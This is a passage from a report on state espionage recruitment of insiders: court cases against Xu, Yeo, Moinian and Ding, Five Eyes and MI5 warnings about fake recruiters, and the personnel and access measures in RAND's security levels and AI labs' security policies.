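The appeals court credits this operation to the FBI and Zheng and does not describe GE's role. The plan required GE at least to keep quiet, because Zheng's excuse for meeting in Europe was a GE business trip. If GE had publicly dismissed him over the download, Xu would have had little reason to come. An employer that discovers such a contact may want to remove the employee immediately, but doing so can end the best chance of catching the recruiter.

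### The trial and the value of the secrets

A federal jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on all four counts in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury convicts Chinese official of espionage crimes*. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and the department noted then that he was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial. The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024.

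Xu argued that he had only wanted publicly available information. The judges answered that he would not have needed an alias, a cover story for his travels or a meeting place hidden from Zheng's colleagues to get it. James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, testified that Xu's behaviour matched the recruitment cycle that all intelligence services use. Olson thought that by the time Xu requested the laptop, he expected his source to start producing. Xu's lawyers objected that Olson was telling the jury what Xu intended, and the trial judge instructed jurors to disregard any such testimony. The requests themselves were in evidence, so the conviction did not depend on Olson's opinion.

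The trial judge also had to estimate the harm Xu had intended, even though Xu's attempt to get the fan-blade technology had failed. GE put the cost of developing one engine at $107 million. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year, which came to about $50 million. The defence called this loss speculative, while the appeals court thought the method conservative. A lab whose training method was stolen would have the same difficulty, because it would know roughly what the research cost but could only guess how much business a rival would gain.

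### Dickson Yeo's consultancy

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson, was recruited after a lecture too. He gave a presentation in Beijing in 2015 while studying for a doctorate in public policy. Afterwards, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. Yeo came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which he accepted as true. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese army but continued to work for the operatives.

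The operatives wanted Yeo to find Americans with non-public information. In 2018, on their instructions, he set up a fake consulting company under the name of a prominent American one and advertised jobs. He received more than 400 CVs, and he told investigators that 90 percent came from military and government personnel with security clearances. He passed on the ones he thought would interest the operatives. An applicant could therefore help a foreign service choose its targets without speaking to a recruiter.

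Yeo also searched a professional networking site. Once he had contacted a few suitable people, the site suggested more, and he checked its suggestions almost every day. He called its algorithm relentless and the habit almost an addiction. People at a frontier lab tend to be connected to one another on such sites, so a recruiter who reaches one of them can easily find others.

Yeo's contacts told him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether he and the target got on well. These questions cover much of the MICE list, and a friendly acquaintance could ask any of them over lunch. Yeo lived in the Washington area for about six months in 2019 and attended think-tank events there to meet people who might write for him.

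Three of the people he recruited had government jobs:

- A civilian who worked on the F-35B fighter with the US Air Force told Yeo about his financial troubles. He wrote a report and gave Yeo information about what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean for the region.
- An army officer at the Pentagon confided that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. He wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo sent at least $2,000 to his wife's bank account.
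- A State Department employee was dissatisfied at work and worried about money. He wrote about a serving member of the US cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000.

A columnist might write about any of these subjects from public material. Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia, so the work could pass for ordinary consulting. But the writers had inside knowledge, and they had begun taking money from someone whose real client they did not know.

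One of the operatives offered Yeo more money if he could turn the army officer into a permanent source of classified information. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019, planning to ask the officer for this information and reveal whom he worked for. American officers stopped him at the airport and arrested him before he could do either. The case shows the plan to move from harmless reports to classified ones, but not whether the officer would have agreed.

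Such a contact is hard to stop because the source becomes afraid to disclose it. The State Department employee told Yeo he was afraid of losing his pension if the department found out about the report. After a single payment, and without Yeo needing to threaten him, he had a strong reason to hide the relationship from the people best placed to help him end it.

In a hotel room in China, one operative asked Yeo for non-public information about artificial intelligence, the US Department of Commerce and the US-China trade war. The agreed facts do not include anything he obtained about AI, but the request shows that Chinese intelligence was looking for such information through paid consulting before 2020, well before TA419 wrote to AI policy experts. A court sentenced Yeo to 14 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

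### Shapour Moinian, who refused at first

Shapour Moinian, a former US Army helicopter pilot, worked in San Diego for a defence contractor with access to classified projects. In May 2015 he asked to connect online with a woman who presented herself as an executive at a company in Hangzhou, China. She offered him part-time consulting and he accepted enthusiastically, according to a summary of the FBI's affidavit by ClearanceJobs (2021). When she said he would have to travel to China for interviews, he replied that his security clearance did not allow him to work for foreign companies. She suggested they stay in touch.

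The same woman contacted Moinian again in June 2016, under a different name and as a recruiter for a different company. She knew that he worked for a defence contractor and offered him consulting work in the aviation industry, again with an interview trip at her company's expense, and this time he went. He had recognised the problem in 2015 and rightly refused, but refusing one offer doesn't protect an employer if a better one comes later. A report to his security office might have led someone to follow up, but the summary of the affidavit doesn't mention one.

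In March 2017 Moinian went to Hong Kong to meet the supposed recruiter, who had offered him general consulting work. He accepted between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash and agreed to provide material about several types of American aircraft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Military Pilot Sentenced for Acting as Paid Agent* states that from this meeting on he knew that the people paying him worked for the Chinese government. At a second meeting six months later, during a stopover at Shanghai airport, he handed over a thumb drive with a contractor's proprietary information.

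The Chinese side gave Moinian a phone for communicating with them and sent further payments to his stepdaughter's bank account in South Korea. He told her the money was for consulting. The transfers came to almost $22,000, and in August 2019 he collected about $22,000 more in cash. Including the first payment, he received a little over $50,000.

Moinian and the recruiter also exchanged affectionate messages. Military Times (2022) reports that the court documents suggest a romance, or at least that Moinian believed there was one. After a trip abroad in 2018, he searched the internet for the difference between sabotage and spying. By then he already knew whom he was dealing with, so he would have learned nothing new from a briefing on fake recruiters.

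He also lied on his security clearance forms in 2017 and 2020, answering no when asked whether any foreign national had offered him a job or consulting work. He pleaded guilty to acting as a Chinese agent and to making false statements, and received 20 months in prison. A lab that asks its staff to declare outside work and foreign job offers would also miss anyone willing to lie. But a clear question would help an honest employee who, like Zheng, might not think a lecture on a family visit was worth mentioning.

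### The Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a warning about recruitment much like Yeo's. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reported that it was the agencies' first joint bulletin of this kind and that the campaign used thousands of job advertisements.

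The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the American edition, describes how China's military intelligence services, or people working for them, recruit on platforms such as LinkedIn, Indeed and the freelance site Upwork. They pose as employees of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for defence and foreign policy analysts. Their companies are usually fake and presented as being based outside China. The recruiters rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information and may interview them by video about their government contacts.

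Successful candidates write a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's foreign relations. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Payment ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, with higher rates for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of someone the writer has never met.

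The agencies list security clearance holders, military personnel and people with indirect access to government information among the targets. Their examples of the last group are academics, journalists, freelance writers, think-tank employees and anyone linked to the defence, security, policy or economic sectors. They do not mention AI. A lab's policy staff and the outside experts they consult clearly fit the description, while an engineer who trains models fits it less well. The Government of Canada's edition, *Safeguarding our secrets*, adds that foreign services want technology of strategic interest and try to recruit targets' friends and relatives.

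The pay suggests that doctoral students, contractors and independent safety researchers between grants are most exposed. A few thousand dollars could matter a great deal to them, though not to a research scientist on a frontier lab's salary, and short paid reports are a normal way for people in these groups to earn money.

The Canadian edition has the most detailed list of warning signs. It describes recruiters with attractive photographs, common names, senior titles that do not fit their apparent age, and jobs at generic consultancies. Job advertisements may contain spelling mistakes, seek an "expert" but require little experience, or promise more money for non-public information. The company may have no physical address and very little online presence.

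Some of these signs are more useful than others. A recruiter can correct the spelling, choose an older photograph and build a better website, and many honest consultants have common names and small companies. A promise to pay more for non-public information is much harder to remove, because obtaining that information is the purpose of the operation. Odd payment arrangements can also be a warning sign. Xu's money reached Zheng through Chen, and Yeo and Moinian's contacts both paid through relatives' accounts.

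The bulletin advises anyone who has been approached to tell their employer's security office, and gives contact details for the authorities. Canada suggests asking for more information about the company if an employer seems suspect. In NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, the head of New Zealand's security service recommends being careful about what you reveal online, and in particular not advertising a security clearance. AI researchers can follow that advice only in part, because published papers already show what many of them work on. They can still keep their profiles from mentioning which internal systems they have access to.

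### MI5's alert about two headhunters

Seven months earlier, on 18 November 2025, MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had sent a similar warning to members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. According to a letter quoted in STV News' *MPs and Lords warned by MI5 over Chinese espionage using recruitment headhunters*, both were contacting people on a large scale on behalf of the MSS, the service that employed Xu. The June bulletin concerns China's military intelligence services, so more than one part of the Chinese state appears to use this method.

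According to PBS, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that economists, think-tank staff and government officials had received similar approaches. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* describes the profiles as belonging to people "believed to be legitimate headhunters" working for Chinese intelligence. If that is right, a target who checked whether Qiu or Shen really worked in recruitment might have found that they did, but this would not have revealed who their client was.

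The messages were typically in broken English and could pass for automated spam, according to *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*. MI5 still thought that people who accepted the connection would have had no reason to suspect that the sender was an intelligence officer. These claims could both be true, because genuine recruiters abroad often write in poor English, and readers are more likely to take it as a sign of carelessness than of spying.

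China rejects the accusations. Its London embassy called the November alert "pure fabrication and malicious slander". After the June bulletin, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it "ironic" for an alliance that itself spies on the world to blame China, according to *China points to irony behind Five Eyes' spy allegations* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN. Western spying would not make the allegations false, but neither warning includes evidence that outsiders can check. The court cases provide stronger evidence, because Yeo and Moinian admitted what they had done and Xu's lawyers could challenge the evidence against him before a jury.

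### Think Before You Link

Britain has run a public campaign against such approaches, called Think Before You Link, since April 2021. It was designed by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government security body that the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has since replaced. NPSA's *Think before you link* sums up the advice in four steps: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager, and remove the contact. According to CPNI's *Think before you link*, the intended audience includes people in companies and universities with access to commercially sensitive technology, so the campaign covers a frontier lab's British staff.

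Most published figures on the campaign measure its reach. CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) reported that the campaign reached more than 450,000 civil servants in its first weeks. It also reported that press coverage raised visits to the campaign's website by 3,630 percent from a month earlier, but gave no starting number. These figures don't show whether people accepted fewer fake profiles or reported more of them.

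An app followed in 2022. According to AppGoblin's *Think Before You Link*, a page on an app-tracking service, it had about 38,200 Android installations by late 2025, equal to roughly 0.3 percent of Britain's 12.8 million professionals. The count leaves out iPhones and anyone who learned the same advice from a poster or a briefing, but it suggests that few people use the app when they get a doubtful request.

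The number of approaches does not measure the campaign's success either. In 2021 MI5 knew of more than 10,000 approaches over five years, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*. A year later the UK government gave a similar figure for the previous year alone. MI5 has since said that fake recruiters working for China contacted more than 20,000 people on LinkedIn. These totals do not show a trend because they cover different periods and use different definitions. A successful campaign could also raise the count by encouraging more people to report approaches.

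The closest thing to independent evidence is a survey of 2,000 British professionals, *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK* (Button, Shepherd and Jung, 2025). It found that about a quarter were poorly prepared, because they either did not check requests to connect or accepted them despite risky features. When the University of Portsmouth (2025) announced the results, it concluded that relying on people to police themselves was not working well. The survey can't establish that, because it did not compare people who had seen the campaign with those who had not, and the share who were poorly prepared might have been higher without the campaign.

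The researchers also found that people who prefer to connect with others like themselves were more likely to reject suspicious profiles. That preference would have done little to protect anyone from Xu, who looked for engineers with ties to China and approached them through a Chinese university. The survey covers only the first request to connect, when the recruiter has usually asked for nothing improper. Zheng's invitation and Yeo's trial reports would have passed that stage easily, because the requests that revealed the recruiters' purpose came later.

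## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working for Chinese start-ups. Security specialists call this kind of case insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access causes harm intentionally, under pressure or because they were deceived. Unlike the employee who was deceived into letting hackers into Ginco, Ding acted on purpose, and the company that offered him a senior post was real. In October 2026 US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a meeting room, but no court has yet tested that accusation.

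### Ding's second career

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. On 13 June 2022 the chief executive of RongShu, a young Chinese company, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested*, a summary of the 2024 indictment. Ding went to China that October and stayed for almost five months, meeting investors who were told he was the chief technology officer and owned 20 percent of the shares. In 2023 he and RongShu's chief executive founded another company, Zhisuan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Ding ran Zhisuan while still employed by Google and did not tell Google about either job.

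Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding copied internal documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors dated the first copy to 21 May, more than three weeks before the emails about the RongShu post. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes him as already being courted when the thefts began, while Bloomberg reported that he had started looking for work in China in 2022. The offer may have encouraged Ding to steal, or he may have been collecting material for a job he was already seeking.

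The documents described how Google builds and runs the machines that train large AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card that connects them. None of the seven categories of trade secret in the case consisted of model weights. A thief with these plans still has to buy or make the chips and build the data centre, which Zhisuan intended to do. One of its documents said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

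The indictment mentioned more than 500 files. By the trial, the government had counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The trial focused on 105 of those documents.

Ding presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing in November 2023. Google heard about the talk, discovered the company and cut off his network access in December, about seven months after the last upload. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but Bloomberg's account of the trial suggests that Ding was exposed because he publicized his company. Prosecutors said a former intern had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, which would have made Google's entry records misleading.

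### The defence and the verdict

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied the documents. They argued that he might have been a bad employee, which is not a crime, and that the documents were not legally trade secrets. To qualify, information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable measures to protect it. The defence said Google had already published much of the technology in patents. The lawyers compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions.

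Ding's lawyers also criticized Google's security. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that some had no confidentiality notice. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one of the lawyers, Grant Fondo, telling the jury that "no one seemed to know what the system was". Fondo also said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the material. Prosecutors replied that Ding had copied more documents when investors asked for technical details, and that the material would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

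After three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each pair of counts concerned one category of secrets, so the jurors must have found at least one real secret in every category. They therefore thought Google had done enough to keep its legal rights, but a frontier lab needs to meet a higher standard to prevent theft.

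### Why the espionage convictions did not stand

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 and left the seven theft convictions in place. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors' main evidence of this came from Ding's application in late 2023 to a Shanghai "talent plan", a state programme that encourages skilled people to work in China. Prosecutors also said he had planned to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

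But Ding had finished copying the documents that spring. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that at a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the same documents to his own computer in December, after his contact with the state bodies. The judge doubted that moving already stolen documents was a new theft, and said the government had not presented it to the jury as one.

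In his ruling, Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding meant to give it secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Even the original verdict did not show that China had recruited Ding. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Ding also approached the talent plan himself, whereas Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer, had sought out the GE engineer.

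On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The maximum sentence for each theft count was ten years. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It had still gone on for almost a year without Google stopping it.

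Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and prosecutors are appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from significant theft. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions do not reverse the court's finding about Ding's intent.

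### A genuine foreign offer and a false one

A false offer misleads the employee about who is making it or what they want, so a careful check may expose it, as Alex Engler's check exposed TA419's invitation. A similar check on RongShu would have found a real company whose chief executive did want to hire Ding. Training to recognise fake recruiters would not have helped either, because Ding understood the offer correctly.

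Some offers are harder to classify because a real university or recruiter can be cover for an intelligence service, as in the GE case and perhaps in MI5's alert. Candidates need to know who will receive their work and who is paying for it, as well as whether the recruiter is real.

A genuine offer from abroad is usually harmless. Engineers may lawfully change jobs and take their general skills with them, and a private Chinese company is not the Chinese government. If a lab treated every foreign offer as an attack, its staff would stop mentioning offers. Ding's case was dangerous because, for about a year and a half, he had access to Google's secrets while he had a personal interest in the success of a company that could use them.

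Rules requiring staff to disclose outside work are meant to reveal that overlap. Google evidently had such rules, since the indictment alleges that Ding broke both his employment agreement and a code of conduct he had signed. The rules can help even when someone ignores them, because an employer that finds an undeclared company can suspend the person's access before it knows whether they have taken anything. They also give honest employees a reason to discuss an offer early, while there is time to agree which projects they should leave. This only works if disclosing an offer doesn't normally get them fired.

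Limits on access can protect documents even when an employee is dishonest. The figure of 160,000 people comes from lawyers who wanted to show that Google had been careless, but if it is even roughly right, most of those people can't have needed the documents for their work. A narrower limit might have kept some of the chip designs from Ding, but it would not have stopped him completely, because his job required access to confidential information about the data centres. Tighter limits also slow work, since people who write software for a chip often need to know how the chip behaves, and someone has to decide each request for access.

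### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company has confirmed the discovery, but claims about who put the recorder there are still allegations. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October. He had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the prosecutors' press release.

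The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan was near the room on about six occasions in September, although he had no authority to use it. He had also allegedly searched for information about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera showed him entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he left a bag in another room the same day, containing his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

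Prosecutors have filed a complaint charging Alfozan with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. No jury has considered the accusations, he is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to examine the device and identify the employee, had reported the matter to the FBI and had dismissed him. It had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). This was the company's early assessment, made while the investigation was still going on, and it does not cover conversations, which a recorder would be most likely to capture. The device's contents were encrypted, so investigators may not have known at that stage whether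 it had recorded anything important.

Officials said the aim was to capture sensitive discussions about OpenAI's technology. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings, and the published allegations do not indicate whether they were for a foreign government, a competitor, a journalist, a financial trade or a private grievance. The allegations include no recruiter, payment or foreign contact, so there is no public evidence that a state recruited him, and his nationality is not evidence of it.

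News coverage has nevertheless linked the case to government spying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an article about OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting former intelligence staff, lists the recorder among the incidents that have put such spying on Silicon Valley's agenda. After an incident like this, a lab can reasonably prepare for foreign spies even if it doesn't know whether it has already had one.

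*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that security researchers thought the case showed a need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Restricting access to documents would help against a theft like Ding's but much less against a hidden recorder, which picks up the voices of people who are allowed to know the secret. The more relevant controls against recorders are locks that admit only authorised staff, cameras at the entrance, and regular searches of the rooms used for the most sensitive meetings. These are affordable for a few executive rooms but less practical for a whole research floor, where colleagues discuss unfinished work at their desks and over lunch.

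### What two cases can show about recruitment

Neither case is confirmed to involve a foreign state recruiting a lab employee. Ding's conviction shows that one engineer at a leading AI company could take many secrets without a fake recruiter, malware or any proven direction from a government. If the OpenAI allegations are true, a second engineer tried to collect secrets in a different way. Labs therefore have reason to limit what any one person can take, whatever their motive.

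Two cases are too few to show how common insider spying at AI companies is. The Justice Department called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, but a small number of convictions may mean that such spying is rare, that companies seldom discover it, or that it is hard to prove in court. In Ding's case, the government persuaded a jury and still lost the espionage counts, which shows how hard such spying can be to prove.

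Both cases also came to light through something other people could see, a speech to investors in one and a device behind a television in the other. Secrets passed on in conversation may leave no visible evidence like this. An approach that the recipient deletes never appears in a court record either, though it should count towards how often AI staff are targeted.

Companies' own warnings do not show how often AI staff are recruited. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on existing staff, but companies list such risks whether or not they have happened. To estimate how often recruitment occurs, labs would need to record the approaches their employees report, including unsuccessful ones, and publish the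 totals.

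## What lab security frameworks require for staff

The common scale for a lab's security comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. The report lists the measures a lab would probably need to withstand the attacker at each of five levels, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND interviewed more than 30 people for the report, including security staff at frontier AI companies, government specialists and two experts on insider threats.

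| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Staff | Devices and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | Security training for new employees | A second login step, such as a code by text message; a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training on social engineering; practice phishing messages from the security team | Hardware security keys for sensitive systems; weights on servers, never on laptops |
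| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for people who can reach the weights | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; few people work with the weights directly |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Closer monitoring of people with direct access; occasional integrity tests | Only approved programs run; no phones near the network; hardware limits on outgoing data |
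| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material | Weights on a network with no outside connection; nobody works on it alone |

RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) covers basic defences against deceptive messages, but its threat model leaves out insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, staff should learn to recognise when an attacker is approaching them. RAND also suggests that the security team stage fake approaches to see whether employees report them.

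SL3 also relies on colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the figure covers only people who were caught, and some of the behaviour may have seemed worrying only in hindsight.

A background check is less useful against a recruitment lure, because it screens for dishonesty, debt or divided loyalties, and an honest person can still be deceived. RAND notes that a spy can pretend to be anyone and to want whatever the employee wants, though people tend to imagine that the spy must persuade the employee to betray the company. Someone who thinks their lab should be more open, or that AI is advancing too fast, might help a stranger who claims to agree.

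The levels describe everything an attacker could do, so a lab does not reach SL4 by stopping one attack by a state. For example, a hardware key would probably have defeated TA419's fake login page, and RAND asks for such keys at SL2. RAND also warns that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, so a lab with excellent network security and careless hiring has not reached a high level.

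RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. For SL3, RAND suggests allowing up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits what comes out, up to 50 to work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

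### Protecting ideas

A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its ideas are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI staff and took details of AI designs from the posts, but did not reach the systems that store and train the models, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on counterintelligence at AI companies.

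Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore proposed a second set of five levels in July 2026 for AI techniques and know-how. Their main measure is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people or systems hold a complete idea. The first two levels mostly extend normal company security. The third adds formal classification of information and controls on insider risk. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

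Compartmentalisation still works after an employee has been deceived into talking, since people can't reveal what they don't know. It can also hinder research, because a person working on data may have the solution to a problem in model design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each lab to decide which ideas are important enough to restrict despite this.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for defense against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though a contributor may not endorse everything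 in the draft.

The draft gives every job at a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The lab also interviews employees at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

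Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth level and above must also give notice of travel. Such rules would have required David Zheng to tell GE about his invitation to Nanjing, and Linwei Ding to tell Google about his start-ups, though Ding evidently ignored similar rules. Staff at the first two levels sign only a standard confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement that the lab monitors them. A junior administrator who hears from a suspicious recruiter might have no specific duty to report the contact, even though an intruder can start from an account with limited access. A lab could ask all staff to report such approaches without imposing the stricter rules on everyone.

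The draft also separates the weights from the computers staff use to read email and talk to recruiters. Systems with direct access to the weights would sit in isolated enclaves, and all code would have to be tested and digitally signed before running there. A malicious coding test on an engineer's laptop would therefore have no direct route to the weights.

SL5 is still mostly a plan. Thiergart's group is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS, an AI safety research programme. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and the draft does not settle whether a private company can ever vet its staff well enough.

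### Which attackers Anthropic's policy covers

RAND noted in 2024 that the labs' own safety policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. It cited Anthropic's September 2023 policy and the trial version of OpenAI's framework from December 2023.

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published a more detailed, non-binding description of ASL-3, the security standard it planned for more dangerous models. The plans included several clearance levels, an insider threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks, and regular searches of its offices for listening devices. Anthropic also intended to let only approved software run on employees' computers, which could block fake coding tests if the rule covers programmers' tools. The plans do not mention fake recruiters or deceptive messages.

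The policy also states which attackers the standard does not have to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required Anthropic to be highly protected against non-state attackers who wanted to steal weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. According to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026), this version excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, whereas earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

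The standard clearly did not cover the threat from an employee who knowingly worked for a foreign service, as Shapour Moinian did. It may also have excluded the threat from an employee whom a state-backed recruiter had merely deceived, depending on what "compromised" means. A lab that meets the standard may still defend against the attackers it excludes, but outsiders can infer little from the lab's compliance about how well it would resist them.

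Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The policy now centres on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry, including in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi read version 3.0 as requiring protection against insider threats. thezvi also read it as recommending that the industry guard against insiders, even the chief executive, and as referring to RAND's SL4.

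The recommendation is much more ambitious than the 2025 standard, but Anthropic separates what it thinks every company should be required to do from what it will do alone. thezvi doubted that the policy would make Anthropic meet its own recommendations. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the May 2025 change showed that a lab can narrow a voluntary promise by amending a footnote.

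### Two-person approval

If one engineer can copy the weights alone, an intruder who controls that engineer's computer can too. Two-person approval prevents this because a colleague must accept any request from the engineer's account, so the intruder would then have to deceive the colleague or hack their computer. The colleague may also ask the engineer about the request and discover that the engineer never made it.

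At SL3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no hidden way to force a change through. Copying the full weights needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, before changes to the code that controls access to weights take effect. Without the delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

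Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between people, so that no single person can unlock the weights. One of the two people approving any operation on the weights must come from the most thoroughly vetted group.

As the DMM Bitcoin theft showed, a second approval helps little if the approver sees only a falsified request. Approvers who receive dozens of requests a day can also get used to clicking "yes", so requiring a second approval works best for rare actions, such as moving a model to a new data centre.

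### Hardware-bound logins

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. Like a passkey, it works only with the genuine site. The secret it contains never leaves the device, unlike some passkeys, which a password manager can copy between a person's devices. A thief therefore has to steal the key or take control of a computer on which the employee uses it.

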